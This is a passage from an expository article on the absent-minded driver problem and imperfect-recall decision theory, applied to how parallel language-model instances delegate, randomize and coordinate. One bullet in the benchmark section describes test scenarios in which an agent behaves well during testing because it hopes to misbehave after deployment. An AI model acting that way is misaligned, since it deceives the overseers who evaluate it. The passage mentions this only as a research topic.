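Suppose the planner finds the fault in the parser. It compares the partial fix, worth 2, with handing over and having the subagent repair the parser, worth 5. By Piccione and Rubinstein's standard, the planner would want to abandon the plan. Battigalli finds this hard to make sense of, because the subagent would see the same brief as always and would not know the plan had changed. The subagent would take the handover to mean that the fault was in the table and repair the table, for a payoff of 0.

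Battigalli therefore assumes that a decision-maker who reconsiders will follow the original plan in every later situation that the plan could produce. It can change only its present action and its behavior in situations that the plan would never lead to. If a subagent receives a brief that the planner would never have sent under the original plan, it can infer that the planner is following a new one, so the planner may be able to signal a change without describing it.

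He proves that every planning-optimal policy passes this test. Some inferior policies pass too. In one such policy from the example, the planner hands over only when the fault is in the parser, and the subagent always repairs the parser. That policy is worth 3.5, but neither the planner nor the subagent can improve it alone.

Battigalli has the driver review his present action, and says that he has nothing to add to the debate about absentmindedness. He contributes an account of what plans are for, in which each later self uses the plan to know both what to do and what to expect of the others. This requires every self to remember the plan, and Battigalli notes that a different theory is needed if they don't. Instances can share a plan in this way if it is in their training or in the standing instructions that all of them receive. A subagent can't rely on a plan that exists only in the planner's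 conversation.

Piccione and Rubinstein agree that the restriction suits a team whose members have trouble communicating, but add that such a team may still be able to pass on an order, as the artillery officers in their example do. If the planner can write "repair the parser" in the brief, the restriction no longer applies, and the planner should drop the old plan.

Halpern, another contributor to the symposium, proposes, as Piccione and Rubinstein describe it, that the driver reconsiders only when he first reaches the information set. If he is reconsidering, he can therefore be sure that he is at the first intersection. In the formula above f is then 1, and the best choice is the planned 2/3.

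Piccione and Rubinstein struggle to justify the driver's certainty that this is his first opportunity to change the plan. He might reason that if he wants to change it now, he would have changed it at any earlier opportunity. But they see no reason why a driver who draws conclusions from wanting to change the plan should draw none from wanting to keep it. For model instances, the proposal would work if the software let only the first call revise the plan. A call with that permission could then tell that it was first, which the driver cannot do. Without such a mechanism, both calls review the plan in the same way, and neither can treat the review as proof that it is first.

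Halpern's second proposal is a richer model that can explicitly represent what the decision-maker knows about the policy in use. Piccione and Rubinstein praise it as the only attempt in the symposium to extend the standard model in this way. Knowledge of the policy matters for an instance, which may see the whole decision tree in its brief but have no good estimate of how often its own model delegates.

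### A program that can replace itself

In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein also give a new version of the paradox. The driver has a program that computes the rational policy from the three payoffs, and he runs it at every intersection. After seeing its answer, he can type Y to carry it out, or N to erase the program and install another that continues with some stated probability at every intersection he reaches.

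If the program really computes the rational policy, it seems that the driver should always type Y. Suppose it recommends the plan and he believes that he would have typed Y at any earlier intersection. He gives probability 3/5 to being at the first one, and expects 1.6 from typing Y. If the replacement continues with probability r, he expects this from typing N:

1.6 + 1.2r − 1.8r²

This is more than 1.6 for every r between 0 and 2/3, so the driver would accept even a replacement that continues only 10 percent of the time. That replacement seems to be worth 1.70, although a driver who used it for the whole trip would average 0.37.

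A driver who always types N can't hold the beliefs behind this calculation. He replaces the program at the first intersection and never sees the question again, so if he sees it now, he must be at the first intersection, where no replacement beats the plan. Typing N therefore looks better to a driver who usually types Y, but not to one who always types N.

The calculation is partly right, because typing N occasionally does help. If the replacement program continues with probability 1/3, the trip is worth 1.33 when the driver always types Y and so keeps the original plan, 1 when he always types N, and 1.375 when he types N a quarter of the time. The gain is possible because erasing the program at the first intersection changes what happens at the second, which gives the driver a crude form of memory. His calculation correctly values one rare exception, but it is a poor guide to a rule that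 he will follow every time.

According to Piccione and Rubinstein, only the 5/9 policy makes Y the right answer for every replacement offered. They add that it is easy to find a test this policy fails. One is the review of the present action, where a call should delegate if it expects other calls to delegate with probability 4/9.

A model instance could receive a similar offer if the delegation probability were stored in a settings file that each call may edit before acting. An edit by the first call would affect both calls, while an edit by the second would affect only the second. Because permission to edit the file adds an action at every decision point, the designer should decide how calls treat the file in the same calculation that sets the probability.

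### Working the plan out again

The simplest answer came later, from outside the symposium, in Wei Dai's 2009 blog post *The Absent-Minded Driver*, which has the same title as the paper by Aumann and colleagues. Dai asks why the driver doesn't just remember the best plan, or calculate it again, and carry it out. This proposal belongs to updateless decision theory, in which an agent works out which rule for turning inputs into actions would have the highest expected payoff over the whole situation, judged from the start, and then does what that rule prescribes for its current input. The agent doesn't base its choice on an estimate of where it is now.

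Wei Dai writes the driver's situation as a short program that calls the same decision procedure at each intersection with a different random input, then converts the results into the usual payoff. The procedure has a description of this program and uses it to calculate which behavior of its own gives the highest average payoff. That behavior is to return "exit" for one third of the possible inputs, so the procedure does that.

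This closely describes a language model called twice with the same brief. The weights are the procedure, and the sampling software supplies the random inputs. An instance that reasons this way assumes that every call with the same context reaches the same conclusion, so it never compares its own new rule with an old rule that another call is supposed to be following.

The post lists several drawbacks of action-optimality. It is more complicated, and several policies may pass the review when only one is best. If the driver can't randomize, no policy passes. Always exiting fails because the driver would then know he was at the first intersection and should continue. Always continuing fails because exiting appears to be worth 2, yet always continuing is still the best plan. So a model that always produces its most likely output could follow Wei Dai's advice, even though every option open to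 it would fail a review of the present action.

The two sides hardly differ on what a driver with a good plan should do. Aumann and colleagues state in *The Forgetful Passenger* that one should do what one planned to do. Piccione and Rubinstein also call commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". The practical disagreement concerns a driver who never made a plan, and many AI instances are in that position. Aumann and colleagues leave him with hard thinking to do. Wei Dai would have him work out the plan at the intersection, using the same calculation he would have used in the bar.

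Wei Dai concedes in the discussion below the post that updateless decision theory doesn't use the probability of being at the first intersection, which makes it unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe. One commenter suggests reversing the order, so that the driver first decides how often to exit and then calculates where he probably is. He can then use that belief for other purposes, such as pricing a bet, but not for choosing how often to exit.

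Another commenter, pengvado, shows what happens if the belief stays in the calculation. Since both calls will follow the same policy p, a call's belief in being first is 1/(1 + p), and its expected payoff is:

(8p − 6p²) ÷ (1 + p)

This formula allows the belief to change with the policy, unlike Piccione and Rubinstein's, but its maximum is at p = 0.53 instead of 2/3. As pengvado explains, it counts the payoff of a two-call run twice, although the run produces that payoff only once. The numerator is twice the planning payoff, 4p − 3p², and is greatest at p = 2/3. Dividing by 1 + p, the average number of calls per run, favors policies that make a second call less often. An instance that maximizes the result gets the best average per call, but a planning payoff of only 1.28. A similar calculation with per-run beliefs gives p = 0.58 and a planning payoff of 1.31. Both formulas are reasonable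 ways to calculate the payoff a call should expect, but the designer wants to maximize the planning payoff.

Economists sometimes take the same shortcut. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) studies a negotiator who loses track of how many offers have been made. The policy that is best when judged beforehand is also optimal whenever an offer arrives, so one can find it without working out what the negotiator believes about the number of earlier offers.

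Piccione and Rubinstein had written that one way out of the paradox is to stop maximizing expected payoff at the intersection when the probabilities there depend on the driver's own actions. Wei Dai's proposal does this and gives the driver something else to maximize. Piccione and Rubinstein's original discomfort remains, because the driver still has to set aside a principle here that works almost everywhere else.

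### The assumptions behind each answer

Piccione and Rubinstein sort the symposium papers by two assumptions: whether there was a planning stage, and what the driver can control from the intersection. The table applies their scheme to the delegation example and adds Wei Dai's answer.

| Position | Plan made beforehand? | What a change of mind now can alter | Probability of delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
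| Piccione and Rubinstein's first review | Yes | This call and any later one | 4/9 |
| Aumann and colleagues | Yes | This call only | 2/3 |
| Gilboa | No | This call only | 2/3 |
| Battigalli | Yes | This call, and situations outside the plan | 2/3 |
| Halpern | Yes | This call and any later one, but only the first call reviews the plan | 2/3 |
| Wei Dai | Not required | Every call with the same context | 2/3 |

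Lipman doubts that there is one true way to model how someone with imperfect recall sees the situation, and Piccione and Rubinstein fully agree. They also report that Lipman and the game theorist Ken Binmore both offer arguments that a policy other than the best plan is reasonable. Binmore expects the right way to proceed to remain mysterious until there are satisfactory models of players as algorithms. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) later developed a family of equilibrium concepts from the idea of multiple selves and proved that every finite game has an equilibrium of each type. Tewolde and colleagues say that how the idea applies under absentmindedness is still controversial, and they work it out separately for causal and evidential decision theory.

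A language model is an algorithm, so some questions that were open to interpretation for the driver have factual answers for an instance. An instance has a plan if its training or prompt covers its situation. Whether other instances change their minds when it does depends on the weights, the context and the sampling settings. If both calls run on the same model with the same brief, they are likely to reach the same new conclusion, so an instance should judge that conclusion as a policy for both. If the other call runs on a different model, the instance can treat that model's behavior as fixed and respond to it. An instance often doesn't know which model handles the other calls, so it also needs to estimate how likely each possibility is.

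Whether to keep to the plan also depends on who made it. The driver in the bar is the same person as the driver on the road and knows at least as much. A designer may know how often jobs fail and how bad a failure is, which an instance can't see from a truncated brief, so a plan that looks wrong to the instance may rest on facts it lacks. An instance can also know something the designer did not. Suppose it learns from a line in its brief that a failed job will lose 2 points instead of scoring 0. Always delegating is then the best policy, so the instance has good reason to depart from 2/3. Every call with that brief includes the same line, so the instances can all make the change together.

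## Which beliefs and decision rules lead back to the plan

An instance that reviews its plan when it is about to act needs a belief about where it is and a decision rule for what its choice can change. It will always want to keep the best plan if it combines causal decision theory with frequency beliefs, or evidential decision theory with per-run beliefs. With either of the other two combinations, it may want to abandon that plan.

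Piccione and Rubinstein proved the causal result in 1997. Oesterheld and Conitzer later analyzed both combinations, and their results are proved again in a 2023 paper by Tewolde and colleagues.

### Causal decision theory with frequency beliefs

The proof uses the slope of the payoff function. In the delegation example, if each call delegates with probability p, the expected payoff is 4p − 3p² and the slope is 4 − 6p. The slope is also a sum over the decision points. Each term is the chance that a run reaches that point, multiplied by what the job would gain if that call alone switched from doing the work to delegating.

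- Every run reaches the first call. If it delegates, the job is worth 4(1 − p) + p on average, and if it does the work, the job is worth 0. This call contributes 4 − 3p.
- A run reaches the second call with probability p. Delegating there is worth 1 and working is worth 4, so the gain is −3. This call contributes −3p.

The sum is 4 − 6p. The same identity holds for every tree, because an expected payoff is a sum of products of probabilities, and the derivative of a product is the sum of the effects of changing one factor at a time.

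A causal instance with frequency beliefs adds up the same terms. It holds the other call fixed, and its belief in each decision point is the chance of reaching that point divided by the average number of calls per run, which is 1 + p. Its expected gain from delegating is therefore:

(4 − 6p) ÷ (1 + p)

Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign, so delegating looks better to the instance exactly when the designer would gain by making every call slightly more likely to delegate. At the best policy, the designer can't gain from any small change, so the instance has no reason to change its action. This is why Aumann and colleagues found a tie at 8/5.

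The slope describes only small changes. If both calls raise their probability of delegating from p to p + e, the payoff changes by (4 − 6p)e − 3e². The last term comes from changing both calls together, and a causal instance leaves it out. At the plan the slope is zero, so a causal instance is indifferent between delegating with probability 2/3 and with probability 1/3. If both calls switched to 1/3, the payoff would fall by 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3.

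The result also depends on the model being able to change its policy by small amounts. If it can't randomize, the best plan is to always delegate, but that plan fails the review because the slope there is −2.

### Evidential decision theory with per-run beliefs

An evidential instance assumes that every call with its context will adopt the same policy it does. If it also has per-run beliefs, it gives each run the weight that run had before the job began, so it calculates the same average as the designer, 4p − 3p², and also chooses p = 2/3.

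In larger trees, some runs never enter the instance's information set. The per-run rule leaves these runs out and divides by the probability that a run enters the set. This doesn't change the choice, because the policy inside the set can't affect whether a run enters it or what happens in runs that never do.

The instance has to apply its beliefs to whole runs. Per-run beliefs gave 0.58 earlier because the calculation used them only to decide how likely each position was, then worked out the job's prospects from that position in the usual way. But under per-run beliefs, a first call is more likely than usual to be in a run that ends there, because such a run doesn't split its weight with a second call. Accounting for this brings the answer back to 2/3.

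This combination also works for a model that cannot randomize. The instance compares always delegating, which is worth 1, with always working, which is worth 0, and keeps to the plan. Tewolde and colleagues show that in a tree without absentmindedness, the two successful combinations approve the same policies.

### When the beliefs and the decision rule do not match

When a causal instance with per-run beliefs reviews the plan, it values delegating at 5/3 and working at 4/3, so it prefers to delegate. If instances delegate with probability p, the expected gain from delegating rather than working is (1 − p/2)(4 − 3p) − 3p/2, which reaches zero when p is about 0.74. At that probability the job is worth 1.32, slightly less than the 1.33 it is worth under the plan.

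An evidential instance with frequency beliefs makes the calculation that pengvado described. It delegates with probability 0.53, and the job is worth 1.28.

These losses are small, but a mismatch can also lead an instance to choose the wrong action. In an example that Conitzer credits to an anonymous reviewer, restated here for model instances, a fair coin decides whether the software starts one instance (heads) or two with identical contexts (tails). Each instance chooses left or right. Left yields 5 on heads and nothing on tails. Right yields nothing on heads and, on tails, 2 for each instance that chooses it. Always choosing left yields 2.5 on average, and always choosing right yields 2.

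With frequency beliefs, an instance gives heads a probability of 1/3. It values left at 1/3 × 5, or 5/3. If it reasons evidentially, it counts the payments to both instances on tails and values right at 2/3 × 4, or 8/3. It therefore chooses right, the worse policy, because it has counted the extra instance twice, once in the probability of tails and once in the payments.

A causal instance with per-run beliefs makes the opposite error and doesn't count the extra instance. In Conitzer's original version of the example, left pays only 3 on heads, so always choosing right has the higher expected payoff, 2 against 1.5. But this instance values left at 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 and right at 1/2 × 2 = 1, so it chooses left.

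The same pattern appears in the refund example, where an instance has to decide whether to check the outbox before emailing a customer. The table compares the four combinations in all three cases.

| Decision theory | Beliefs | Probability of delegating | Check the outbox if a duplicate is worse than the delay by a factor of | Choose left if it pays more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Frequency | 0.67 | 21 | 4 |
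| Evidential | Per-run | 0.67 | 21 | 4 |
| Causal | Per-run | 0.74 | 40 | 2 |
| Evidential | Frequency | 0.53 | 11.5 | 8 |

The first two rows agree with the best plan in every column. The errors in the other rows grow with the number of instances. If tails started ten instances instead of two, left would be the better policy when it was worth more than 20. A causal instance with per-run beliefs would choose left when it was worth more than 2, and an evidential instance with frequency beliefs would choose it only when it was worth more than 200.

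The evidential combination works only if the instance treats its own choice as conclusive evidence of what its copies choose. Suppose an instance allows for random sampling, so that choosing right makes it only 50 percentage points more confident that the other instance also chooses right. With per-run beliefs, it would then choose left whenever left was worth more than 3, although the correct threshold is still 4. Causal reasoning with frequency beliefs doesn't use this evidence, so misjudging its strength does no harm. This is an advantage for language models, because their instances' choices match imperfectly and an instance can rarely measure how closely.

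### Bets that guarantee a loss

Philosophers have tested the same combinations with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that a person would accept one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. Hitchcock's bets on the Sleeping Beauty coin are a Dutch book against a causal reasoner with per-run beliefs. Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015) credits Kai Draper and Joel Pust with pointing out that these bets fail against an evidential reasoner, who counts both losses on tails.

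Draper and Pust also found a Dutch book against halfers who raise their probability of heads to 2/3 on learning that it is Monday. The bookmaker offers one bet on Sunday and another after telling Beauty the day. Because each bet is offered only once, evidential reasoning doesn't prevent the loss. This Dutch book doesn't work against double halfers, who still give heads a probability of 1/2 after learning that it is Monday.

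Briggs constructed a Dutch book against evidential reasoners with frequency beliefs. The table shows Hitchcock's bets and examples of the other two kinds. A tiny bonus on each bet would make them all attractive.

| Who accepts every bet | Sunday bet | Later bet | Total on heads | Total on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoner with per-run beliefs | Lose 15 on heads, win 15 on tails | At each waking, win 10 on heads or lose 10 on tails | −5 | −5 |
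| Halfer who moves to 2/3 on Monday | Lose 15 on heads, win 15 on tails | Once, after learning it is Monday, win 10 on heads or lose 20 on tails | −5 | −5 |
| Evidential reasoner with frequency beliefs | Win 25 on heads, lose 25 on tails | At each waking, lose 30 on heads or win 10 on tails | −5 | −5 |

Briggs also offered a proof that the two successful combinations are immune to Dutch books in the original problem and in variants of it. The idea is that a thirder multiplies the probability of tails by the number of wakings, while an evidential halfer multiplies the stakes by the same number, so both accept the same bets.

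But the proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Conitzer shows what can happen when she doesn't. In his variant, she always wakes twice. One coin makes Monday's room white or black. Another decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite color from Monday's. She is offered these bets:

- Before the experiment, she can take a bet that wins 22 if Tuesday's room is grey and loses 20 if it isn't.
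- In each white or black room, she can take a bet that loses 24 if Tuesday's room is grey and wins 9 if it isn't.

If she accepts every bet, she loses 2 overall whatever happens. If Tuesday's room is grey, she wins 22 and loses 24. Otherwise she loses 20 and wins 9 twice.

Suppose she wakes in a white room. It is equally likely to be Monday with a grey room to come, Monday with a black room to come, or Tuesday after a black room. Halfers and thirders agree on this, because no run contains two white rooms. A causal reasoner expects to lose 2 on the room bet and refuses it. An evidential reasoner assumes that she would also accept in a black room, so she expects to gain 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4 and accepts. By symmetry, she accepts in a black room too.

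She mistakenly judges accepting in black rooms by a biased sample of runs. Accepting in a black room loses money only if a grey room follows, and seeing a white room has already ruled that out. Over all runs, accepting the bet in both colors of room loses 3 on average.

Tewolde and colleagues' rule that a choice is evidence only about its own information set also avoids this trap, but it suits language models poorly. An instance that treats its choice as evidence about similar contexts should, as in Wei Dai's proposal, judge one policy for all those contexts over every possible run, including runs that its own context rules out.

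Causal reasoners can lose money in another way if somebody can predict their choices. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Abram describes a Dutch book against causal decision theory that doesn't work against evidential decision theory, but is unsure how persuasive such arguments should be. In a related example that Oesterheld and Conitzer published in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy at most one. She has already put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75 percent of the time.

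A causal buyer treats the contents as fixed. At least one box must contain $3, so whatever he believes about her prediction, he thinks some box has at least an even chance of containing the money. That box seems to be worth at least $1.50, so he buys it. But he finds the money only 25 percent of the time and loses 25 cents on average. If offered the chance the day before, he would have paid 20 cents to skip the sale, a certain loss he could have avoided by buying nothing. The scheme requires a seller who can predict the buyer, so it fails if he chooses with a coin toss that she can't foresee.

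People who disagree about decision theory draw opposite conclusions from these bets. Zhang argues that causal decision theory is unsuitable for the Sleeping Beauty problem, which would leave thirders open to a Dutch book. If Zhang is right, Briggs's results favor the halfer. But Conitzer's colored-rooms example is then a problem for both halfers and thirders, unless they limit what a choice is evidence about.

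### Policies that pass the review but are not the best

The best plan passes the review under either successful combination, but a worse policy can also pass. How easily a worse policy passes depends on the combination and on the number of information sets.

With only one information set, an evidential instance with per-run beliefs compares every possible policy at its planning value, so only the best one passes. A causal review can also pass a worse policy. In the earlier example of two parallel samples that need the same date format, always using format A passes the causal review even though format B is worth twice as much. Always using A fails the evidential review because an instance that considers switching to B assumes that the other sample will switch too.

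This advantage can disappear when there are two information sets. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example in which a decision-maker makes two choices in a row and forgets the first before making the second. The earlier file-naming example has the same form. Suppose the job is worth 2 if both instances use a new scheme, 1 if both use an old scheme, and 0 if they differ. If the policy is to use the old scheme at both stages, either instance would reduce the job's value from 1 to 0 by switching alone. Evidential reasoning doesn't help here, because the two contexts are different and each instance takes the other's policy as given.

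An example in Tewolde and colleagues' 2023 paper separates the two reviews. An instance chooses left, center or right. Center ends the run. Left passes the job to another instance with the same context, which must choose right for the run to earn anything. Right passes the job to a final instance with a different context, which chooses X or Y. The run earns 5 if the choices are left, then right, then X, and 1 if they are right, then Y. Every other run earns 0.

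| Choice in the first context | Choice in the second context | Expected payoff | Passes the causal review | Passes the evidential review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center | X | 0 | Yes | No |
| Right | Y | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Left or right, by a fair coin | X | 1.25 | Yes | Yes |

Always choosing center passes the causal review because the payoff of 5 requires one instance to choose left and another to choose right, and a single change never produces both. An evidential instance considers using the same random mixture in every call that shares its context, and finds that a fair coin flip between left and right has an expected payoff of 1.25. But if the current policy is right followed by Y, even an evidential instance finds no improvement, because switching to left helps only if the final instance also switches to X.

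Finding the best plan therefore requires comparing policies that change the actions at several information sets together. A designer can do this before the job starts. An instance can also do it if it knows the whole tree, but the other instances have to make the same calculation and break any ties in the same way.

If the job involves an opponent, there may be no stable plan. In the 2024 paper by Tewolde and colleagues, the forgetful penalty taker faces a goalkeeper, who dives toward whichever side she favors. If she tosses a coin at each of her two decisions, her choices often differ, and she would do better to pick one side with certainty. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player could gain by changing policy alone.

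The requirement can be weakened. The equilibria that Lambert, Marple and Shoham defined in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (2018) exist even in games like this one. Halpern and Pass, in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, take the planning stage as basic. Their players commit to policies before the game starts, but the policies must remain optimal even in situations the players did not expect to reach.

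### How well algorithms find good plans

Finding the best plan is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large tree. In February 2026, Tewolde and colleagues released a benchmark of 61 problems to see how well existing algorithms do in practice. The trees range from fewer than 100 points to about 23 million, and come in three kinds:

- The simulation problems are larger versions of the trees described earlier, in which an agent can't tell a test from real use. Some have several scenarios, so an agent may behave well in one because it hopes to misbehave in another after deployment.
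- In the subgroup problems, an agent searches a network of people for suitable candidates, such as blood donors. To protect privacy, it has to forget everyone who turned out to be unsuitable. This resembles a game of Battleship in which the player remembers only the hits.
- The random problems have randomly generated trees, with payoffs between 0 and 1.

The researchers compared eight algorithms. Gurobi, a commercial solver, is guaranteed to find the best policy if it finishes. The other seven use the slope to improve a policy until no small change helps, so they search for policies that pass the causal review with frequency beliefs. Three of these seven are forms of gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the policy slightly in the direction of improvement.

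The remaining four are forms of regret matching, a method used in poker programs. For each action, it keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current policy. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. In the delegation example, if the basic version starts with a delegation probability of 0.5, it moves to 1, then 0.25, 0.73 and 0.66, and settles at 2/3.

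Most runs had a four-hour limit. The researchers ran each gradient method from 12 random starting points and reported the median. They tried 4 settings for two of these methods and 27 for the third, AMSGrad, and kept the fastest. Regret matching has no settings to tune.

| Method | Problems on which it converged, out of 61 | Problems on which it had the best payoff, out of 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 17 | 22 |
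| Gradient descent | 44 | 27 |
| Optimistic gradient descent | 44 | 27 |
| AMSGrad | 60 | 37 |
| Regret matching | 51 | 43 |
| Regret matching+ | 55 | 43 |
| Predictive regret matching | 48 | 45 |
| Predictive regret matching+ | 49 | 43 |

Several methods could tie for the best payoff on the same problem. AMSGrad converged most often, but regret matching usually found policies that were at least as good. Regret matching+, which resets negative totals to zero, had the best average rank for both speed and payoff. On a simulation problem with about 13,000 points, it took one second to find a policy that Gurobi needed more than four minutes to find and confirm.

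The benchmark also gives some idea of how far a merely stable policy can fall short of the best one. Gurobi finished 14 of the simulation and subgroup problems, and the slope-following methods matched its payoff on all of them. They did worse on random problems. On one with about 7,000 points, the best policy was worth 0.53 and the slope-following methods reached at most 0.50. On another with about 42,000 points, Gurobi ran out of time but had already found a policy worth 0.69, compared with 0.65 for the best slope-following method and 0.55 for ordinary gradient descent.

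These tests evaluated solvers, not language models, on trees written out in full. However, training by reward also follows a gradient and can stop in similar places. The good results on the structured problems are encouraging for designers, whose tasks probably resemble those problems more than random trees.

However, Tewolde and colleagues construct a family of payoff functions on which all the slope-following methods can settle on a policy far worse than the best one. One example is (x¹⁰ − 0.1)² ÷ 0.1, where x is the probability of one action. The payoff is 8.1 when x is 1 and only 0.1 when x is 0. From any starting point below about 0.79, these methods move x to 0, so a single random start fails about 79 percent of the time. A designer who tries ten random starts and keeps the best result will miss the better policy only about 10 percent of the time.

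## Carrying out one policy across many instances

In the delegation example, each call should delegate with probability 2/3, and the plan is worth 1.33 only if the two calls draw separately. Piccione and Rubinstein model such a plan as the driver using a random device again at every intersection, which they distinguish from a single draw at the outset that settles all his later choices. If he tosses a fair coin at each intersection, the trip is worth 1.25 on average. If he tosses it once in the bar and follows the result at both intersections, the average falls to 0.5, because he never gets home, which requires a different action at each intersection.

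Calls may also share a draw only some of the time. Suppose the second call repeats the first call's draw in a share s of jobs and makes its own draw in the rest. Under the plan, a shared draw is worth 2/3 and separate draws are worth 4/3, so the job is worth:

4/3 − 2s/3

When s is 1/2, this falls to 1, the same value that always delegating achieves without randomness. A designer who knows about the overlap can do slightly better by raising the probability of delegating. But once s reaches 2/3, always delegating is the best policy.

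A shared random draw is useful when choices have to match and an opponent is trying to predict them. The forgetful penalty taker needs to pick the same side twice without the goalkeeper predicting which. He could do this if he were able to write down the result of one coin toss and read it each time he chooses.

### Where a model's randomness comes from

The software samples a model's output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities before each draw. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so two calls with the same context should act alike. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that even then, the responses of commercial services are not perfectly deterministic. A designer can't rely on that variation either, because nothing makes it occur at the right frequency.

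At higher temperatures the software samples separately for each call, so calls with the same context are independent, but they still often choose the same action. Two calls that each delegate with probability 2/3 match 56 percent of the time, and at a probability of 0.99 they match 98 percent of the time. Independent sampling therefore doesn't help if the model's probabilities are far from those in the plan.

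Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, examined the scores from which OpenAI's GPT-4o computes its probabilities. On some instructions to choose at random, the most likely token was more than a million times as likely as the second. At temperature 2, the highest the service allows, the second token would still appear only about once in 1,100 answers. Restoring a 70/30 split between the two would take a temperature of about 17.

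*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a model reasons before it answers, the reasoning may already have committed it to one option. Once the model has written "so I should delegate", its answer is almost certain at any ordinary temperature. Any randomness in the choice comes from earlier tokens, which steer the reasoning toward one option or another, and the plan doesn't specify how likely each line of reasoning should be.

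The wording of a brief can also act as a shared coin toss. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had six models play matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by differing. When the prizes are equal, the matching player should choose each option half the time. With reasoning on, every model in that role chose whichever option the prompt listed first in at least 96 percent of replies. Foster put each option first in half the prompts, so the overall split was close to even, although hardly any single prompt produced a mixture. Suppose a model delegates under half of the possible wordings and does the work under the other half. Both calls in a job receive the same wording, so the job is worth 0.5, as with the single toss in the bar, rather than the 1.25 it would be worth with a separate toss for each call.

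Instances with slightly different contexts make partly correlated decisions. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, argue that agents built from one base model tend to behave similarly in similar situations. A message that all the agents read can strengthen this correlation. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) studies commuters who choose between two roads and do best when traffic splits evenly. It suggests that agents built from the same model may interpret a forecast alike, so that decisions that would otherwise be independent become correlated.

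### How closely models follow stated probabilities

The simplest test is to ask a model to give an answer with a stated probability, repeat the request in fresh conversations, and count the answers. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with probability 45 percent and otherwise "0". It answered "1" in 2 of 100 calls. Across the probabilities tested, the model nearly always gave whichever answer had the higher requested probability. Raising the temperature to 2 made essentially no difference, and seven other models behaved the same way.

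Jang and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-4o. When they asked it to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the two probabilities, it switched to B. They measured error as the share of probability that would have to move to match the target. Across five tasks, the error averaged 0.52 for plain requests and 0.43 when the model reasoned step by step. It was only 0.03 when they asked the model to describe the distribution in a single answer.

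The models work out the right proportions but don't follow them. Yang and Zhang also found this in a realistic case, where a fragment of genetic material matched two genes equally well and the model had to assign it to one so that the overall counts stayed accurate. All five models they tested concluded that they should choose gene A 40 percent of the time, but then almost never chose it.

In another test, Gu and colleagues told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at random, each with equal probability. An attacker facing a guard that does this succeeds 75 percent of the time. Over 1,024 calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected one server 70 percent of the time, another 30 percent, and the remaining two almost never. An attacker who learned this would succeed 99.9 percent of the time.

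More capable models are not reliably better at sampling. *UnpredictaBench*, by Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), contains 448 sampling problems and checks whether 100 of a model's answers could plausibly have come from the right distribution. No model passed more than 40 percent of the problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed about 15 percent and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5 percent, while a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters passed about 18 percent. One reason may be the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared 15 pairs of models before and after this training, and the trained version picked numbers less evenly in every pair.

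Foster's November 2026 experiment tested newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It used nine stated probabilities, including the 2/3 from the delegation plan. Without a tool, none of the six models followed them reliably, and showing a model its own earlier choices did not fix this.

A history of earlier answers can also replace one fault with another. Yang and Zhang asked for two answers in one reply, each to be "1" with probability 49 percent. The first was nearly always "0" and the second nearly always "1", as though chosen to balance the first. The overall share of "1"s is about right, but the answers are not independent. Parallel samples can't balance each other this way, because each is generated without access to the others.

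### When exactly one of eight should act

Suppose eight parallel samples each find that a customer is owed a refund, and exactly one of them should send it. They have identical contexts, so they share one probability p of acting. The chance that exactly one acts is:

8 × p × (1 − p)⁷

If each of eight samples independently sends the refund with probability p, the chance that exactly one sends it is 8p(1 − p)⁷, because any of the eight could be the one that acts and the other seven must all hold back. This success rate is highest at p = 1/8, where it equals (7/8)⁷, or about 39 percent. At that value of p, no sample sends the refund in about 34 percent of jobs, and at least two do in the remaining 26 percent. With more samples, the best success rate falls toward 37 percent.

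Trying again helps only if a failed round does no harm and the samples can find out how the round went. They would then succeed within three rounds about 78 percent of the time. This method doesn't suit refunds, because if two samples act in the same round, they have already refunded the customer twice.

These figures assume that each sample acts with probability 1/8. If a model always takes the likelier option, none of its eight samples acts and every job fails. Always taking the likelier option does much less harm in the delegation example, where a model told to delegate two times in three would always delegate and still earn 1 of the possible 1.33.

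If each sample has a distinct run number, the rule "send the refund if you are number 1" succeeds every time, even when the samples don't know how many of them there are. If each sample instead decides at random whether to send the refund, the right probability depends on the number of samples. With three samples, a probability of 1/8 succeeds 29 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the correct 1/3.

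Splitting up a list of jobs is harder still. If eight samples each pick one of eight jobs at random, they cover about 5.3 jobs on average and all eight in only 0.24 percent of attempts. Giving each sample its run number again solves the problem, because sample 5 can take the fifth job.

### Dividing work without messages

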